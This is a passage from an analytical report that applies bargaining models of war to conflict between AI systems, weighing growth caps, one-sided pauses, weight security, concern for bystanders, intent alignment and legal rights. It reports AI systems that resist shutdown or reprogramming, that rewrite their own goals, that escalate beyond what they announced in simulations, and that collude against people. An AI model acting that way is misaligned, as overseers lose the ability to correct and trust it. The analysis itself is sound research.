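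The large number of systems raises the risk of conflict. Two hundred systems form 19,900 pairs. Even if each pair had only a one in 10,000 chance of fighting in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fight that year would be 86%. Fights could also last a long time, since an attacker might need many attempts to destroy all ten backups at once.

Cheap backups cause much of this, because they make fighting less destructive. But banning them could be dangerous. Suppose a ban raised *d* to 0.30, so that the systems passed the checks on power and private information. If the ban also raised the gain from striking first from 0.02 to 0.25, the systems would fail the first-strike check, because its threshold would be 0.21.

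Turning these verdicts into probabilities and multiplying them would be a mistake. The losses from fighting, *d*, set the threshold for three of the checks, so one wrong estimate of *d* would distort the result three times. A single failed check can also be enough for a fight, however well the population does on the others.

### Limits on growth that bind everyone

Suppose the three governments agree that no system may multiply its capability by more than 2.25 next round, and that all will grow equally afterwards. X's chance of beating Y then rises to 0.60 instead of 0.70, which halves Δ to 0.10, below the threshold of 0.18. X could expect to take 0.51 by force next round, leaving up to 0.49 for Y, more than the 0.425 Y expects from fighting now. X also has a reason to accept the limit, because without it X faces an attack that would leave it with an expected 0.425.

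This works only if X gives up the extra growth permanently. If X postpones half of it by a round, the odds still reach 0.70. Suppose each side values the next round at 99% of the present one. Even if Y got all the chips for two rounds and 0.405 of the value after that, the deal would be worth only 0.417 to it, so it would still attack. X would have to spread the same growth over at least four rounds (a year). Halving Δ would also do little for the autonomous systems, because it would bring them to 0.05, almost exactly at their threshold, and nobody is there to impose the limit on them.

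Matched limits also need a way to check compliance. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The companies would then move computing power from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

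A percentage cap on capability research has an advantage for keeping the peace because it preserves the ratio of research computing between rivals. If X has 300,000 chips and Y has 100,000, a 15% cap leaves X with 45,000 for that research and Y with 15,000, the same 3-to-1 ratio as before. A flat cap of 15,000 chips each, though it looks fairer, would cut X's chance of winning from 0.75 to 0.50 if the odds follow research computing. X would then be the declining party and would have a reason to resist the 0.25 shift.

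According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would let a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. That could produce matched limits among American companies if the Center set comparable bounds for all of them. Between countries, it would be a one-sided limit. In the invented case, a law that bound only X could still work, since only X is growing faster than the limit, but Y and Z would need to verify that X was obeying it.

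Timing is a serious weakness. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a system whose capability doubled every four months would double more than four times before then. The Commerce Secretary could halt a model much sooner by emergency order, but an order against one company would be a one-sided pause.

### When only one party pauses

A one-sided pause itself shifts power, and the effect depends on who pauses. The table shows what happens if a national system stops growing for one round.

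| Who pauses | X's chance against Y next round | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.70 | 0.20 towards X |
| X | 0.40 | 0.10 towards Y |
| Y | 0.78 | 0.28 towards X |
| Both | 0.50 | None |

If X pauses, the shift towards Y stays below the threshold. But when X opens its data centre a round late, its chance jumps from 0.40 to 0.61, slightly more than the jump it postponed. Y would also be the stronger side just before that jump, and so better placed to attack. X's pause helps only if the parties use it to agree on what happens next.

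If Y pauses, it falls further behind. Y wouldn't attack to prevent a pause it had chosen, though it would have a strong reason to cancel the pause. If others tried to force the pause on Y, it would have more reason to fight than if nobody paused.

A recent case shows how hard such a shift can be to measure. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

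If Anthropic had stopped all progress for six weeks while an equal rival's capability kept doubling every four months, Anthropic's chance of winning a contest between them would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.44. But Anthropic continued its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the model probably underestimates the effect a little. Falling three days behind would lower Anthropic's chance of winning by about 0.004. Nobody expects these companies to go to war, but rival states would also find it hard to judge how much a pause had slowed the other side.

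Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research would continue with a slightly older model (*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, 2026). Häggström calls the offer inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026).

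Critics like Häggström ask how much time a delay gives for safety work. Its effect on conflict depends on how far the waiting party falls behind, and so on how fast its rivals are growing. Between equals, a 37-day lag would lower the waiting party's chance of winning from 0.50 to about 0.45 if capability doubled every four months, but to about 0.30 if it doubled every month. A voluntary wait that is harmless now could therefore cause a large shift in power later if growth speeds up.

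Rivals also have to believe that a pause is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic itself has said a wider pause would need participation from the leading labs and a credible way to show that they had slowed.

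Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The bargaining model supports part of each position. A pause is convincing evidence that a party wants a deal only if the party gives up something that an insincere party would keep. But the more it gives up, the more the odds shift against it, so a long one-sided pause makes most sense for a party with a comfortable lead.

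The security work may do more to preserve the balance of power than the delay does. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At a four-month doubling time, a rival 6 months behind would have a 0.26 chance of winning, and one 12 months behind would have a 0.11 chance. If the rival stole the leader's weights and could run them equally well, its chance would rise to 0.50. That increase of 0.24 to 0.39 would give the leader a reason to attack if it saw the theft coming and fighting would destroy only 15% of what was at stake.

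### Counting harm to bystanders

The 200 autonomous systems might lose only 5% of the hardware in a fight that also cut the power to several towns. If they cared about the people there, they would count that harm among their own losses from fighting.

Let *b* be the harm to bystanders as each system counts it, measured as a fraction of the disputed value. If both systems in a pair subtract *b* from what they expect from fighting, a preventive attack makes sense only when

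Δ(1 − *d*) > *d* + 2*b*.

For the autonomous systems, the left side is 0.095. With *b* = 0.03, the right side rises from 0.05 to 0.11, so they now pass the check on power. They still fail the check on private information, because a pair can be overconfident by at most 12 points and still pass, and the assumed figure is 20.

If only the declining system cares, the right side is 0.08 and that system still has a reason to attack. Being the only one that cares also weakens its bargaining position. With even odds, it would now accept 0.445 instead of 0.475, and a rival that knew this could demand the difference. Owners might therefore remove the concern from their systems, and a system that could rewrite its own goals might remove it too. A rival could also move its hardware next to a hospital to discourage an attack, which would make any mistake much worse.

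There is little evidence that this feature would persist in a serious dispute. Claude agents committed no simulated crimes in Akkil and colleagues' town, even though nobody enforced the rules, but they may have been following the rules rather than acting out of concern for victims. In Payne's nuclear games, an older Claude model often escalated further than it had announced. An assessor could run the same simulated dispute with and without people living near the target. If a system concedes no more when people are at risk, it probably isn't taking harm to them into account.

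### Whether intent alignment is enough

Intent alignment would not settle the dispute between the national systems. Under the assumptions above, Y's government does better by attacking before X grows, and a system trying to do what this government wants might advise it to attack and then carry out the attack well. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, likewise expect conflict between systems that rival groups of people have aligned with their own narrow interests.

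Alignment would still prevent a system from starting a war that its owner didn't want, and would make the system and its owner less likely to act as separate parties. Neither benefit applies to the autonomous systems, which have no overseers.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's sequence for the Center on Long-Term Risk asks when technical work aimed specifically at conflict would add anything to work on alignment. Two conditions have to hold:

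1. AI systems won't always avoid conflict that is materially costly.
2. Intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing the risk. It is insufficient if aligned systems could still end up in a conflict that none of their overseers would endorse after reflection. It is unnecessary if developers can make even a misaligned system less likely to fight.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni consider only conflict that no overseer would endorse. They leave aside wars that people order for bad reasons, since better AI design can't fix human motives. Their argument therefore doesn't cover an attack that Y's government would still favour on reflection, which only changing the incentives would prevent.

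The most obvious objection is that an aligned system could consult its overseers before doing anything drastic. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) describes three kinds of case in which this would fail. Developers might already have locked in a design that leaves the system unable to prove its strength or make credible promises. The system might have unintentionally distorted what its overseers want. Or a catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to stop a system that had misunderstood them.

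People could also leave the research on conflict to aligned AI systems, which might do it better. That seems reasonable unless someone has to make binding choices before the research is done. For example, a government that fixed its AI system's bargaining policy this year couldn't base that policy on research finished later.

Even if alignment fails, changes to the training environment might reduce the risk of conflict by making a system less spiteful or less risk-seeking early on, before it learns to behave well merely because training rewards it. The sequence tentatively recommends studying where conflict-seeking preferences come from and finding ways to stop aligned systems from locking in disastrous bargaining decisions. Its overview acknowledges that AI systems that cooperate better might also collude against people.

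### Legal rights as a basis for bargains

To reduce conflict between AI systems and people, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, as corporations can. Under present law an AI system is property, so its owner can shut it down or reprogram it at will, and a capable system with different goals has a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best to disable the other. Legal penalties would add little deterrence, because the AI system already expects its owner to shut it down.

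They also reject a simple right not to be shut down. People couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI grew more capable, and it would benefit one side mainly at the other's expense. Contracts are different because both sides gain from trade. For example, people might give an AI system computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Over many such exchanges, peace becomes worth more than destroying the other side and losing all future trade.

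The same reasoning can apply between AI systems. Suppose peaceful trade between two of them creates extra value *T*, measured as a fraction of what they dispute, and a fight would end that trade. A preventive attack then requires

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d* + *T*.

For the autonomous systems, a *T* of just 0.045 would remove the reason to attack. Property rights could also establish who owns what, which would make incompatible demands less likely. In the dispute over the 100,000 chips, they would also help the system whose start-up closed, because it could go to court itself and put up a deposit that it would forfeit by attacking.

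However, Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as a single player. When there are 200, a system that destroys another still has 198 to trade with. If a system's trade with all 199 others were worth half as much as the disputed hardware, its trade with an average partner would be worth about 0.0025 of the hardware's value, far too little to prevent an attack. The threat of losing trade would deter attacks much better if the others refused to deal with an attacker, but each of them would be tempted to keep trading.

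The larger number of systems also has an advantage. Salib and Goldstein accept that people and AI couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach. If one AI system destroyed another, the rest would survive, and perhaps a backup of the victim could sue. But it would be difficult to force a powerful attacker to pay.

Other objections are harder to answer:

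- Rights need a court that can enforce them. The autonomous systems have no such court, and neither do rival states. The company agents have one, but their owners can already make contracts and sue.
- A system that can own property can also save up for a war. In Fearon's model, income during the fighting can make a settlement impossible.
- It is unclear who would be bound by a contract if a system copied itself and then deleted the copy that had signed. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI system from another.

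Legal rights therefore seem most useful for independent systems within a country whose courts can reach their hardware and money. Salib and Goldstein say that rights would not solve every problem, and suggest adding legal duties for AI systems.

### Comparing the safeguards

An assessor can use the table to match a safeguard to a failed check. Most of the evidence comes from models or simulations, because nobody has tested these measures in a real conflict between AI systems.

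| Safeguard | Condition addressed | Evidence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched limits on growth | Power shifts | Powell's model; Tingley's experiment gives indirect support | A flat cap can itself shift power, and a party may cheat secretly |
| One-sided pause | Power shifts, if the rising party pauses | Calculations only | A larger jump when the pause ends, or a longer lead for a rival |
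| Better security for model weights | Sudden shifts through theft | Calculations only | Rivals may find it harder to judge a system's strength |
| Conditional disclosure | Private information | Proofs that assume reliable commitments | Exposes weak points if a commitment fails |
| Training against spite | Conflict-prone preferences | Tests can detect spiteful choices, but none shows that training prevents them in a real dispute | A system may learn to hide spite |
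| Rule-enforcing platform | Lack of enforcement | Blocking stopped the simulated crimes in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' tests | A dishonest host can favour its own side |
| Safe Pareto improvements | Incompatible commitments | Proofs for simple games | Systems may demand more if a clash seems harmless |
| Concern for bystanders | Low cost of fighting | Calculations; simulations give mixed signs | Rivals can exploit it or use people as shields |
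| Intent alignment | War that owners don't want | Conceptual arguments | The system may fight more effectively for an owner who does want war |
| Legal rights for AI systems | Lack of enforceable bargains | Salib and Goldstein's model of AI and people | Systems can save up to fight, and courts may be unable to control them |
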